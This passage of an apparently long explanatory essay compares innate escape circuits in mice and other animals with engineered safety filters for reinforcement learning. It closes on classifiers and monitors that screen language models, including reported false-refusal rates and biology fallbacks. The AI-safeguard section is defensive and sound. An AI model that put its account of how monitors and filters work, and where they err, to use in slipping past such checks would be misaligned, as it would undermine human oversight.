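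Activity in the deep SC and the dPAG also fell in Conway and colleagues' mice after the six days. Erasure of the innate response could explain this, but so could stronger inhibition from the vLGN, which should reduce activity in the SC and therefore in the dPAG. Silencing the vLGN in the trained mice would help show which explanation is right. If they fled again, the innate response would still be there.

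### Relearning to fear the disc

Conway and colleagues then paired the looming disc once with an electric shock. A day later the mice froze at the disc again, though they did not hide significantly more. A shock alone did not bring the freezing back, so the effect was not just a general increase in alarm. Pairing a shock with a disc that darkened without growing did not bring it back either. The mice had also seen that disc for six days, but it had never frightened them. Their earlier fear of the looming disc apparently made that fear easier to relearn.

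The relearned response seems to use different neurons from the innate one. Calcium activity in the deep SC and the dPAG stayed low after the shock, even though the mice were freezing again. However, the number of cells containing the activity marker FOS did recover in these regions, so the midbrain may still take part.

The researchers also found cells in the ventral hippocampus, a region involved in emotional memories, that were active when mice first saw the disc. They labelled these cells and later silenced them with light. Silencing them did not affect the original innate response, but it blocked the relearned freezing in eight mice. The same mice froze at the disc 90 seconds later, when the light was off.

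These experiments show only that relearned fear needs the labelled cells, although the paper's full title links both extinction and relearning to the hippocampus. Silencing the cells after the six days of training did not bring the innate response back, so they do not appear to suppress it. Other hippocampal cells could still help mice learn that the disc is harmless.

### One mechanism or several?

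Several mechanisms are probably involved, partly because different kinds of training change different parts of the response. Williams, Snively and colleagues (2025), in *Interpeduncular GABAergic neuron function controls threat processing*, showed looming discs to 31 male mice on three consecutive days, with a shelter available. The mice ran to the shelter as promptly and as fast as before, but they froze less when the disc appeared and left the shelter sooner afterwards. These changes occurred between days and not within a single session, whereas Lenzi and colleagues' mice stopped fleeing after 16 minutes of training.

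Williams and colleagues traced part of this adaptation to the interpeduncular nucleus, a midbrain region rich in inhibitory neurons. Its response to the disc shrank over the three days. Silencing its inhibitory neurons while the disc was present made the mice freeze less and spend less time in the shelter, but did not change how soon they reached it. Activating these neurons on the second and third days made the mice reach the shelter sooner, which suggests that the declining activity contributes to the adaptation.

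Neurons within the nucleus differ in their effects, however. When the researchers silenced only those that project to the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus in the brainstem, mice kept spending a long time in the shelter over the three days, while controls gradually spent less. These neurons seem to help the animal adapt, even though silencing the wider population reduced hiding. The evidence is fairly thin, as the difference in how the two groups changed had a P value of 0.048.

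Mice also differ a lot in how quickly they habituate. In *Neural circuit underlying individual differences in visual escape habituation*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) showed 52 male mice ten looming stimuli at least two minutes apart. Thirty-five mice responded promptly every time, 16 habituated quickly and one never responded. The quick habituators escaped on about 36% of trials on average. They reared up more often when the disc appeared, and their pupils were smaller afterwards, so they seemed attentive but less aroused. The researchers classed a mouse as a quick habituator if it took at least 5.5 seconds to run on even one trial, so the group may include some mice that were slow from the start rather than quick to habituate.

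The disc activated the SC's connection to the ventral tegmental area more strongly in the persistent escapers. In the quick habituators, the stronger response was in the SC's connection to the mediodorsal thalamus, a region that helps regulate arousal. Stimulating this thalamic connection while the disc was presented delayed escape, but silencing it in quick habituators changed only how long they stayed in the nest, not how soon they responded. They responded sooner when the researchers silenced the mediodorsal thalamus's input from the insula, a cortical region that combines signals from the body with emotional information. The insula may therefore do more than the SC connection to delay these mice's responses.

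The vLGN and the arousal circuits could still work together. A calm mouse might escape less often early in training, which would help it learn if recent escapes interfere with learning. Recording from the vLGN in both groups from Liu and colleagues' study could test this.

### When experience strengthens or redirects escape

Experience can also make mice more likely to flee. After Fratzl and colleagues showed mice the high-contrast disc that lowered their vLGN activity, the mice spent more time in the shelter, abandoned more approaches to the place where the disc had appeared, and fled more often when nothing was on the screen.

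Living conditions also affect escape. In Lenzi and colleagues' experiments, mice that had lived in a group in a large, enriched pen fled on 26 of 45 trials, while mice that had lived alone in the same kind of pen fled on 17 of 18. Two days alone in an ordinary cage were enough to make escape very reliable. Familiarity with the arena made Bohl and colleagues' mice readier to flee, and *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior* reports the same effect. Adult mice in that study mostly froze at the disc, but fled most often after three days of getting used to the arena and shelter.

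Experience also determines where a mouse runs. Vale and colleagues trained mice to expect a shelter in one place, then moved it to the opposite side of the platform. They played a threatening sound only after each mouse had found the new shelter by itself. Four of nine mice ran to the new shelter the first time. The other five ran to the old place, but four of them then went straight on to the new one, so those four already knew where it was. All nine mice came to run consistently to the new shelter, after four trials on average.

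In another test, the researchers removed a shelter from the centre of the arena. Mice still ran to the empty centre when they heard the sound and sometimes stayed there for up to 15 seconds, although mice normally avoid open spaces. They were evidently running to a remembered place, and reaching it was enough to end the run even though it offered no protection. Once mice had time to discover that the only shelter was closed, they mostly froze in response to an overhead disc. Five minutes after the researchers reopened the shelter, the mice fled to it again.

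Mice can choose a sensible escape route without having practised it. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, Claudi, Campagner and Branco (2022) gave mice several paths to a shelter. After about ten minutes of exploration, the mice preferred short paths that led roughly towards the shelter, even the first time they fled. A mouse can therefore learn the layout while it is safe and rely on an innate preference when it has to run.

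## In what sense do these circuits bypass learned evaluation?

A mouse that runs from its first looming disc has no record of past rewards and punishments from which to work out what running is worth. Saying that its defence circuits "bypass" learned evaluation can mean at least four things:

- the circuits work without the cortex;
- they act sooner than deliberation could;
- they need no history of reward;
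- they override the animal's competing goals.

One claim can hold without the others. For example, hunger might still suppress a reaction that needs no history of reward, and a fast reaction might still depend on the cortex.

### Working without the cortex

The claim that these circuits bypass the cortex is informative only for mammals, since insects have no cortex. Mice can flee from a looming disc when either the primary visual cortex or the higher visual areas are silenced. Each experiment left the rest of the cortex working, so neither shows that a mouse with no working cortex would reach its shelter. The cortex also influences normal escapes, since its effect on dPAG neurons changes rapidly when a mouse has conflicting motives.

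The claim is weaker for humans. Activity in the periaqueductal gray rises as a threat gets closer, but Evans and colleagues also place the midcingulate cortex in the human circuit for very close threats. However, nobody has shown that people need this region to flee.

### Acting before deliberation

*Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice* (eLife, 2026) used software to classify the responses of 140 male mice to looming discs over 3,862 trials. It counted 458 direct escapes and 1,667 escapes after a period of assessment. In the study's model, a direct escape begins before the disc finishes its first half-second expansion. Nearly four in five escapes were slower, leaving time for some evaluation. The delay does not prove that the mice compared their options, because a simple build-up of evidence to a threshold also takes time.

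Even a very fast escape can draw on earlier evaluation. Evans and colleagues suggest that the brain may compute parts of an escape in advance and store the results. For instance, a mouse that has explored an arena already knows where the shelter is when the disc appears. Reaction time can also be longer than decision time, because prey facing an ambush may decide to flee but wait until the predator can no longer change course.

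### Needing no history of reward

The evidence is strongest for the claim that these circuits can trigger a defensive reaction without prior learning. Mice flee from the first looming disc they see, without any history of reward, although learning can later suppress the reaction.

An animal born with a readiness to flee still needs a suitable threshold. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares such defences to a smoke detector, which people set to go off too easily because a missed fire costs far more than a false alarm. Suppose that a flight costs 1 unit of lost feeding and energy, that an attack costs 200 units if the animal stays, and that flight always saves it. If the chance of an attack is p, staying costs 200p on average. Fleeing is better when

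200p > 1, or p > 0.5%

When a signal is right at that threshold, 199 of every 200 flights it triggers are false alarms. Animals also flee from much more reliable signs of danger, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all their flights. The threshold also depends on how well flight works. If running saves the animal only half the time, the threshold doubles to 1%.

The animal does not need to know any of these numbers. Over many generations, animals that fled too rarely were more likely to be killed, and those that fled too often lost food and chances to mate. The survivors passed on thresholds that suited the average dangers and missed opportunities their ancestors had faced. An individual can therefore inherit the result of an evaluation without having to learn it. The inherited threshold can be wrong in new surroundings, such as a laboratory where looming discs are harmless.

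### Built-in responses that cost food

The best-known evidence that built-in responses can override an animal's goals comes from experiments with food. In one procedure that Dayan and colleagues analyse, a key lights up before food arrives, but a pigeon that pecks the key gets no food on that trial. Pigeons peck less under this rule but do not stop. Ordinary instrumental learning cannot explain this, because pecking never brings them food.

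Dayan and colleagues explain it as a competition between two influences on behaviour. Let Q₁ be the learned value of holding back, Q₂ the learned value of pecking, and v the average reward the bird expects when the key lights up. The bird holds back with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−μ[(1 − ω)(Q₁ − Q₂) − ωv]))

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the Pavlovian urge to peck. As before, μ sets how strongly the bird prefers the option with the higher value. When ω = 0, the formula reduces to the purely instrumental rule.

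Holding back always earns 1 unit of food and pecking earns 0, so with practice Q₁ approaches 1 and Q₂ approaches 0. The expected reward v settles at the fraction of trials on which the bird holds back. With μ = 5, the results are:

| Pavlovian weight ω | Trials on which the bird gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

In every row, the bird has correctly learned which action brings food. It still loses food because expecting food makes it peck, and the more often it gets food, the stronger that expectation becomes. The pigeon's response therefore bypasses the learned value of actions but depends on a learned prediction of food. A mouse's response to its first looming disc depends on neither.

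*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes similar conflicts outside the laboratory. The Brelands had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly for exhibitions and advertising. Their pigs quickly learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually earning food after four or five coins. But over weeks or months, the pigs began to drop the coins and root at them along the way. Eventually a pig could take ten minutes to move four coins about two metres and did not get enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier did not help. A raccoon that had to put two coins in a box spent minutes rubbing them together instead.

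Pigs root for food, and the Brelands suggest that rubbing could help a raccoon remove the shell of a crayfish. They call the shift from trained behavior toward such instinctive behavior "instinctive drift". Their report mostly describes selected cases, so it shows that drift can be severe but not how common it is. In one task, about 20% of chickens dragged capsules into their cage and pounded them on the floor, even though a peck or two in the other direction would have earned food.

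Dayan and colleagues suggest that drift appears late because practice turns planned actions into habits. An animal that plans can foresee that rooting will delay its food, but habits don't involve this forecast, so a built-in response may interfere with them more easily. They propose testing this by damaging the brain regions that support planning or habit.

### Chicks that chased their food away

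In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) tested the conflict with 40 hungry chicks in a narrow runway. Whenever a chick moved, a motor moved the food cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as the chick, so a 1 cm step towards the cup widened the gap by 1 cm and a 1 cm step away narrowed it by the same amount. For the other 20, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so a chick could still reach it by walking towards it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time.

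| What moved | Success when it moved twice as far | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| The cup and all the visible surroundings | 22% | 94% |

When the cup stayed still, chicks in each of the four groups reached it on at least 96% of trials, so they could walk and wanted the food.

Dayan and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they cite it as a case in which chicks could not learn to run away from food to get it. When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks in the reversed condition at some point succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting point, although they later got worse. When the surroundings moved too, one chick succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. It sidestepped along the runway watching a piece of glittering tape above the cup, and lowered its head only when the tape was directly in front of it. If it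 looked down too soon, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Hershberger explained the result by visual guidance rather than Pavlovian learning. He argued that a chick walks so as to make the image of its goal grow, and that its legs automatically correct any error. When the runway reversed the effect of walking, each correction made the error larger. Both explanations fit the successful chick, because looking away from the cup removed both the sight of food and the visual guidance. The experiment therefore shows that chicks can keep approaching food even when this keeps them from getting it, but it doesn't establish why. The chicks were also only four days old at the start and had hardly walked before, so older birds might do better.

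One chick provides a rare defensive example. After the moving cup had hit it several times, the chick became afraid of the cup and tried to flee. The cup followed twice as far as the chick ran, so fleeing brought the cup closer, and the chick became less and less able to stop.

Researchers have rarely made built-in defences work against an animal's interests in this way. Dayan and colleagues point out that food almost always makes animals approach, whereas a threat may make them freeze, withdraw or fight, so it is harder to choose one response to penalise. They mention squirrel monkeys that bit their leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it. But most of the evidence that built-in responses override learned evaluation to the animal's detriment comes from feeding, and it may not apply to flight.

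### Flight as a trade-off

Field biologists usually treat flight as a compromise. In the model Ydenberg and Dill published in 1986, the expected loss from staying rises as a predator approaches because capture becomes more likely, while the loss from fleeing falls because the later an animal leaves, the less feeding it gives up. The animal should flee at the distance where the two losses are equal.

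As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that staying costs 100/d when the predator is d metres away, and that fleeing at that distance costs c × d, where c reflects the value of the food. The two are equal at

d = √(100/c)

With c = 1, the animal flees when the predator is 10 metres away. If the food is four times as valuable, the animal waits until the predator is 5 metres away.

Cooper, Samia and Blumstein (2015), in *FEAR, Spontaneity, and Artifact in Economic Escape Theory*, report that hundreds of studies support the predictions of economic models of escape in many kinds of animal. Prey flee from farther away when the risk is higher. They let a predator come closer when fleeing would mean abandoning food or a social opportunity, although fewer studies have tested this. Most of the experiments used a person as the predator because a person's approach is easy to repeat, but prey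 may not always respond to a person as they would to a natural predator.

An animal may behave as the model predicts without calculating what it would lose by fleeing or waiting. Dill and Ydenberg (1987), in *The group size*, studied water strider larvae no more than two days old. The larvae fed on a dead fly while an adult, which sometimes eats larvae, glided towards them. Pairs fled at a greater distance than lone larvae, but in groups of three to five the distance fell again. Dill and Ydenberg suggest that lone larvae notice the adult too late, while larvae in larger groups can wait longer because the adult is less likely to catch any one of them. Their curve has three adjustable constants for only five group sizes, so its good fit is weak support for this explanation. Still, the larvae had little time to learn how dangerous waiting is, so the adjustment for group size is probably largely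 inherited.

Hunger can also change the response within the circuit that detects the threat. Evans and colleagues describe experiments on zebrafish larvae in which hunger increased serotonin signals to the optic tectum. More tectal cells then responded to small, food-like objects, which may favour approach over escape. Fasted crayfish escape from an overhead shadow less often. So neither animal necessarily needs a separate step to compare food with danger.

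### How reward and rank change a mouse's escape

The 2026 eLife study tested the trade-off in mice. A mouse left its nest and ran along a one-metre corridor to a port that gave water, a 10% sugar solution or nothing. When it came within 20 cm of the port, a disc expanded overhead ten times. The disc was either faint (20% contrast) or dark (99%), and each of the 62 mice had the same disc and reward in every trial. The researchers divided each mouse's first ten trials into an early and a late phase at the point where its behaviour changed.

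The table shows how many trials have a recorded delay before flight, which indicates how often the mice fled:

| Disc | Reward | Early phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint | None | 35 of 43 (81%) | 43 of 59 (73%) |
| Faint | Water | 37 of 42 (88%) | 49 of 88 (56%) |
| Faint | Sugar | 24 of 29 (83%) | 15 of 71 (21%) |
| Dark | None | 31 of 31 (100%) | 66 of 67 (99%) |
| Dark | Water | 21 of 21 (100%) | 59 of 59 (100%) |
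| Dark | Sugar | 32 of 32 (100%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |

At first, the reward made no detectable difference. After a few harmless trials, mice that could drink sugar mostly ignored the faint disc, but almost every mouse still fled from the dark one. In the late phase, a better reward made mice flee from the dark disc sooner. The researchers suggest that valuable food makes a mouse more vigilant, perhaps because the risk from predators is higher at good feeding places.

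They needed this extra assumption because reward subtracts from the evidence for escape in their model. If the dark disc stayed at full size, the average evidence would level off at 0.81 without a reward, above the escape threshold of 0.71. Subtracting the fitted value of sugar would lower it to 0.67, so mice should have fled less. To match the mice's actual behaviour, the researchers also had to increase the strength of the threat signal by 77% when sugar was available. They chose that increase to fit the data, so the fit is not independent evidence that vigilance was the cause.

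The mice's responses also varied with social rank. The researchers ranked nine pairs of thirsty males by which mouse could force the other out of a narrow tube. Under the dark disc, dominant mice fled sooner, faster and further than subordinates, and spent less time near the water. The statistical tests treated trials as independent, although individual mice contributed multiple trials, so the results are less certain than the P values suggest.

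A longer route to safety was one disadvantage that had no clear effect. Mice defended themselves about as much when the nest was further away or when barriers lengthened the route to it. By contrast, Evans and colleagues note that the distance to a refuge affects when squirrels and other animals flee. The researchers suggest that an overhead threat is too urgent for a mouse to take the distance into account. The corridor was also short, so the extra distance may have made little difference to the risk.

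### Where each claim holds

| Claim | Best support | Where it fails or remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Works without the cortex | Mice under a looming disc, with visual areas silenced | Mice with the whole cortex silenced; escape in humans |
| Acts before deliberation | Direct escapes in mice; escapes driven by giant neurons in fish and flies | Slower escapes in mice; prey watching a distant predator |
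| Needs no history of reward | Mice and newly hatched chicks at their first encounter with a threat | Threats that an animal has to learn about |
| Overrides competing goals | Mice under a dark disc, with modest rewards | Mice under a faint disc after a few trials; hungry crayfish and zebrafish; prey watching a distant predator |

Whether a defensive response requires a history of reward depends on whether the animal has to learn the threat. The response's speed and its ability to override other behavior depend more on how imminent the threat is. Cooper and colleagues describe a zone close to the predator in which prey flee as soon as they detect it. At longer distances, prey watch the predator and take into account what they stand to lose.

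Immediate flight could still result from weighing costs, because the risk in the near zone is so high that fleeing is clearly better. With the costs from the smoke detector example, staying when an attack is nearly certain would be worthwhile only if the food were worth almost 200 times the cost of a flight. A little sugar for mice that were not thirsty was worth far less than that. A stricter test would offer very hungry mice much more valuable food under a dark disc. If they kept fleeing even when it left them underfed, as the pigs kept rooting, that would be much better evidence of an override.

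## How does a fixed safety filter work beside a trained policy?

A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and is designed to override the policy under conditions its builders can specify exactly. In animals, by contrast, it is hard to show that fleeing overrides learned values.

A filter has four parts:

- The safe set contains the situations from which some available course of action still avoids the forbidden outcome indefinitely.
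- The monitor predicts where a proposed action would lead and checks whether that is inside the safe set.
- The intervention rule determines when the filter changes an action and how it chooses the replacement.
- The fallback action is the protective action that the filter substitutes, such as braking.

The safe set leaves out many situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car travelling at 20 m/s that is 10 metres from a wall has not crashed, but no driver could stop it in time.

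One control step runs as follows:

1. Sensors measure the current situation, and the policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts every situation the action could lead to, given the disturbances the designers allowed for.
3. If all of these are in the safe set, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. If any is not, the filter substitutes a safe action.
5. The machine carries out the action, and the cycle starts again, often dozens of times a second.

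### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at a rate b. It needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s with a braking rate of 8 m/s², that distance is 25 metres, so the car is in the safe set if the obstacle is at least 25 metres away.

Now the policy proposes an acceleration a for one control step of length Δ. The filter has to allow for the distance the car covers during the step and for the longer stopping distance afterwards. The action is safe if the gap is at least

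vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/(2b)

For an acceleration of 2 m/s² lasting 0.1 seconds, the car covers 2.01 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 25.5 metres to stop. The filter must therefore intervene if the gap is under about 27.5 metres. One common rule is to substitute the safe action nearest to the proposed one:

| Gap | Action after the filter |
|---|---|
| 28 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s², as proposed |
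| 27 m | Coast |
| 26 m | Brake at about 4 m/s² |
| 25 m | Brake at 8 m/s² |

The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rate. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33.3 metres to stop from full speed. A filter that still assumes 8 m/s² starts braking only 25 metres from the obstacle, so the car hits it at 10 m/s despite braking as hard as it can. The designers could assume 6 m/s² at all times, but on a dry road the filter would then start braking 8.3 metres earlier than necessary. Designers of smoke detectors face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers.

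### What makes a filter perfect

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call a filter perfect if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the safe set. Let A_safe(s) be the set of actions in situation s after which every possible next situation is in the safe set, and let φ(s, a) be the action the filter carries out when the policy proposes a. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

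- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

A filter that always brakes meets the first condition but not the second. The safe set must also be the largest possible, or the filter would block some safe actions. The definition doesn't specify which safe action replaces a rejected one, so at 27 metres a perfect filter could make the car coast or brake hard.

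### Shields, barrier functions and backup controllers

Engineers have several ways of approximating a perfect filter. Shielding, which Alshiekh and others applied to reinforcement learning in 2018, uses a simplified model with a finite number of states. The designers start with all the states that are not failures. They remove each state where every available action could lead to a failure or a removed state, and repeat this until no more can be removed. The remaining states are the safe set. During operation, the shield allows an action only if all its possible results are in that set.

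A control barrier function, h, is positive inside a safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, and the condition becomes

a ≤ b(κh/v − 1)

With κ = 10 per second, the filter forbids accelerating at 2 m/s² when the gap is under 27.5 metres, which matches the earlier result. With κ = 1 per second, it starts intervening at 50 metres and slows the car more gently, but it also rejects many safe actions.

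The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal among those that meet the condition. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues use the same rule in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and compare it to a person holding back a habitual response.

With a backup controller, the filter does not need to calculate the safe set in advance. It simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by a fixed fallback policy such as full braking. It accepts the action only if the simulated run avoids failure and ends in a situation known to be safe, such as standing still. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which the previous step's check already showed would work. The choice of fallback limits which actions the filter can accept. If the car could swerve around the obstacle but the fallback only brakes, the filter will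 reject actions that a swerve would have made safe.

The choice often depends on how complicated the machine is. Oh and colleagues note that the standard method for calculating the largest safe set exactly does not scale beyond six continuous variables. For robots with dozens of variables, researchers train neural networks to approximate the set.

### Does a filter limit what the policy can learn?

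As Oh and colleagues proved, a policy with a perfect filter can eventually perform as well as the best policy that never fails. Many engineers have assumed that a filter reduces performance because it stops the policy from exploring freely. The policy may also get stuck proposing an unsafe action that the filter keeps replacing.

They treat the filter as part of the environment. If the policy proposes accelerating when the gap is 27 metres, the car coasts, and the policy learns what that proposal leads to as it would learn anything else about its surroundings. The main assumptions are:

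- A perfect filter exists and does not change over time.
- Every training episode starts inside the safe set.
- The environment and the rewards follow rules that do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.

Under these assumptions, the system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in place if its usual conditions hold, such as trying the actions often enough. If the resulting policy's return is within ε of the highest possible with the filter, it is also within ε of the best safe policy's return, as long as the policy keeps running through the same filter.

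The proof of the last result relies on the definition of a perfect filter. The best achievable value V of a situation is the highest sum of immediate reward r and expected future value, where a discount factor γ below 1 gives later rewards less weight. With the filter, the policy may propose any action, but the system carries out φ(s, a):

V(s) = max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next situation)]

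A perfect filter turns the full range of proposals into exactly the set of safe actions. Maximising over all proposals therefore gives the same best value as maximising over the safe actions alone.

If a filter blocks some safe actions, training is still safe, but one of the blocked actions may have been the best. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the policy learns, and a policy that occasionally fails might get more reward than any safe one.

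Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheeled robot. In one task, it drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it circled quickly inside a square wall. They compared two filters with two baselines. One baseline ended the episode after a violation, and the other, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), allowed a limited expected number of violations. They trained each method five times.

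The filter with a simulated backup had no violations in either task. The filter that relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a situation was safe had some violations, but fewer than either baseline. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the baselines. In the circling task, the simulated backup also sped up learning, probably because without it, driving fast near a wall leads to many useless crashes.

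These results support the theorem, but the conditions were favourable. The robot could always stop, and the simulation included nothing like an unexpectedly wet road. The violation counts also cover only the 100,000 or 150,000 steps of training the task policies. They exclude the two million simulated steps on which the researchers first trained the fallback, which presumably included many failures.

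### Adding the filter after training

The theorem does not cover a policy that first trains without a filter, which may have learned a plan that the filter blocks. Suppose the shortest way to a goal leads through a gap that is too narrow to be safe. A policy trained with the filter learns that heading for the gap gets it nowhere, so it goes around. A policy trained without the filter may keep heading for the gap while the filter keeps stopping it, so the robot stays safe but never reaches the goal.

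In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated games between four-legged robots. In the first game, two robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each tried to reach the other's end first. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. In the second game, one robot attacked and the other defended.

The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained task policies with this filter in place. For comparison, they trained policies with four other methods and tested each without the filter and with it added after training, which gave eight baselines. Every method had five training runs. In the table, the arrows show the change from adding the filter, and "Safe" is the share of games in which the robot broke no safety rule.

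| Training method | Symmetric game: wins | Symmetric game: safe | Asymmetric game: wins | Asymmetric game: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the filter in place | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends after a violation | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Penalty for each violation | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| Limit on violations (CPO) | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
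| Limit on violations (adjustable penalty) | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer, but they still played much worse than robots that had trained with it. In the asymmetric game, three of the four methods won less often with the added filter. The win rate of the method that ended episodes after a violation fell by 22 percentage points, with no improvement in safety. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, so the filter intervened often and disrupted their play.

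The policies trained with the filter were also harder to exploit. In the symmetric game, their strongest opponent's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 11 percentage points, compared with 54 to 75 points against the baselines. Wu and colleagues proved that perfect filtering can produce policies that no opponent can exploit, provided both players act safely.

Even with the filter running throughout, about one game in ten included a violation. The filter was a neural approximation, so it had no guarantee like the one in the braking example. The researchers also tested a real robot against a person, with ten trials per method in each role. As an attacker, the robot trained with the filter scored in seven trials and stayed safe in eight, compared with five and six for the best alternative. Ten trials are too few to confirm a difference that small. The alternatives ran without a filter, so this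 test cannot show what adding one later would have done.

### Fixed and learned filters

Engineers can train a fixed filter instead of writing it by hand. The filters in both of these experiments used neural networks that the researchers trained beforehand and left unchanged while the task policy learned. A filter can also keep learning as the system gathers data, which is useful if nobody knows in advance how the machine will respond to each action.

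Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) developed a filter of this kind in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*. Their method learns a model of the machine from data, estimates where the model is unreliable, and trains the filter inside the model to avoid both failures and unfamiliar situations. The policy learns with this filter in place and collects new data, which improves the model. The region where the model is reliable grows, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

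For each situation, the filter learns a boundary through the space of possible actions and allows only those on one side. It then chooses

the a that minimises ‖a − π(s)‖, subject to w·a ≥ c

Here π(s) is the action the policy proposes, and the filter learns w and c, which set the boundary's direction and position. The car has only one control, so its boundary would be a maximum acceleration. The filter receives a reward for each step without a failure or an unreliable prediction, and a small penalty for being restrictive. When the researchers removed that penalty, the filter still prevented failures, but the policy performed worse. The filter's reward did not include the policy's task reward, but the researchers added training situations from successful runs so that the filter would not be too strict in them.

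They tested the method on two simulated tasks, moving a cart to a goal while balancing a pole and making a two-legged figure walk, with ten training runs each. The baselines were a method that limits expected failures, a method that learns a filter by interacting with a simulator, and a model-based learner with no safety mechanism. The method had at least 100 times fewer failures than any baseline, and on the cart task it failed at most once per run.

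This comparison excludes failures during the initial data collection, but the baselines that did not use that data had the same number of uncounted steps. Of the three safety methods, this one earned the most reward on the cart task and about as much as the better of the other two on the walking task. The learner without a safety method earned more on both tasks. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares a perfect filter with the best safe policy, not with an unrestricted one.

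The theorem assumes that the filter stays the same, but updating the filter changes the environment in which the policy learns. Eisele and colleagues keep the filter fixed within each round, then retrain both the filter and the policy from scratch. This separates the filter's learning from the policy's but requires a lot of computation.

A learned filter's guarantee is also usually probabilistic. If a system stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ at every step, as in Lederer and colleagues' definition, its guaranteed probability of staying safe for K steps is (1 − δ)^K. With a 0.1% risk per step, this is only about 37% for 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds of driving at ten steps a second. The actual probability may be much higher, because 37% is a lower bound.

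### Classifiers that screen language models

AI companies use a looser kind of filter for language models. A classifier, usually a smaller AI system, checks what users ask and what the model writes, and blocks content that looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system meant mainly to keep Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company trains the classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what the model may and may not help with. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making a chemical weapon.

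The first version, from 2025, increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), these increases limited how practical the system was to deploy. The newer version first screens every exchange with a detector that adds very little computation because it reuses calculations the language model has already made. It sends only suspicious exchanges to a second check, which takes more computation and considers the request and the answer together.

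The two-stage filter saves compute because the second stage rarely runs. If the first stage uses c₁ of compute per exchange, the second uses c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges reach the second, the average is c₁ + f × c₂. With invented overheads of 0.5% for the first stage and 35% for the second, and 1.5% of exchanges reaching the second, the average overhead is about 1%. Anthropic reports a similar figure for the real system. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that system refused about one in 2,000 harmless requests (0.05%).

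An average over all users can hide much higher error rates for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from one standard test but 26% of those from a harder, graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones were not good enough at chemistry.

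More capable models have led Anthropic to accept more false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. As a fallback, a less capable model answers any request that a classifier flags. At launch, Anthropic said the model's safeguards as a whole triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. In August 2026, the company rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic reported that the later Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards triggered more often than those of the less capable Opus 5.

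Monitoring a model can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI checks for misaligned behaviour whenever its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools in public deployment, and describes the computation required as significant.

### Why nobody can calculate a safe set for text

The car's filter works because the measured gap determines whether the car has crashed, and the laws of motion determine what each action leads to. Text has no equivalent of either. A dangerous answer causes harm outside the conversation, and that harm depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. Scientists who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Anthropic notes that in cybersecurity, the difference between legitimate and harmful work is often who is doing it and with what authorisation. So no calculation on the text alone can determine whether an answer is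 safe for a particular reader.

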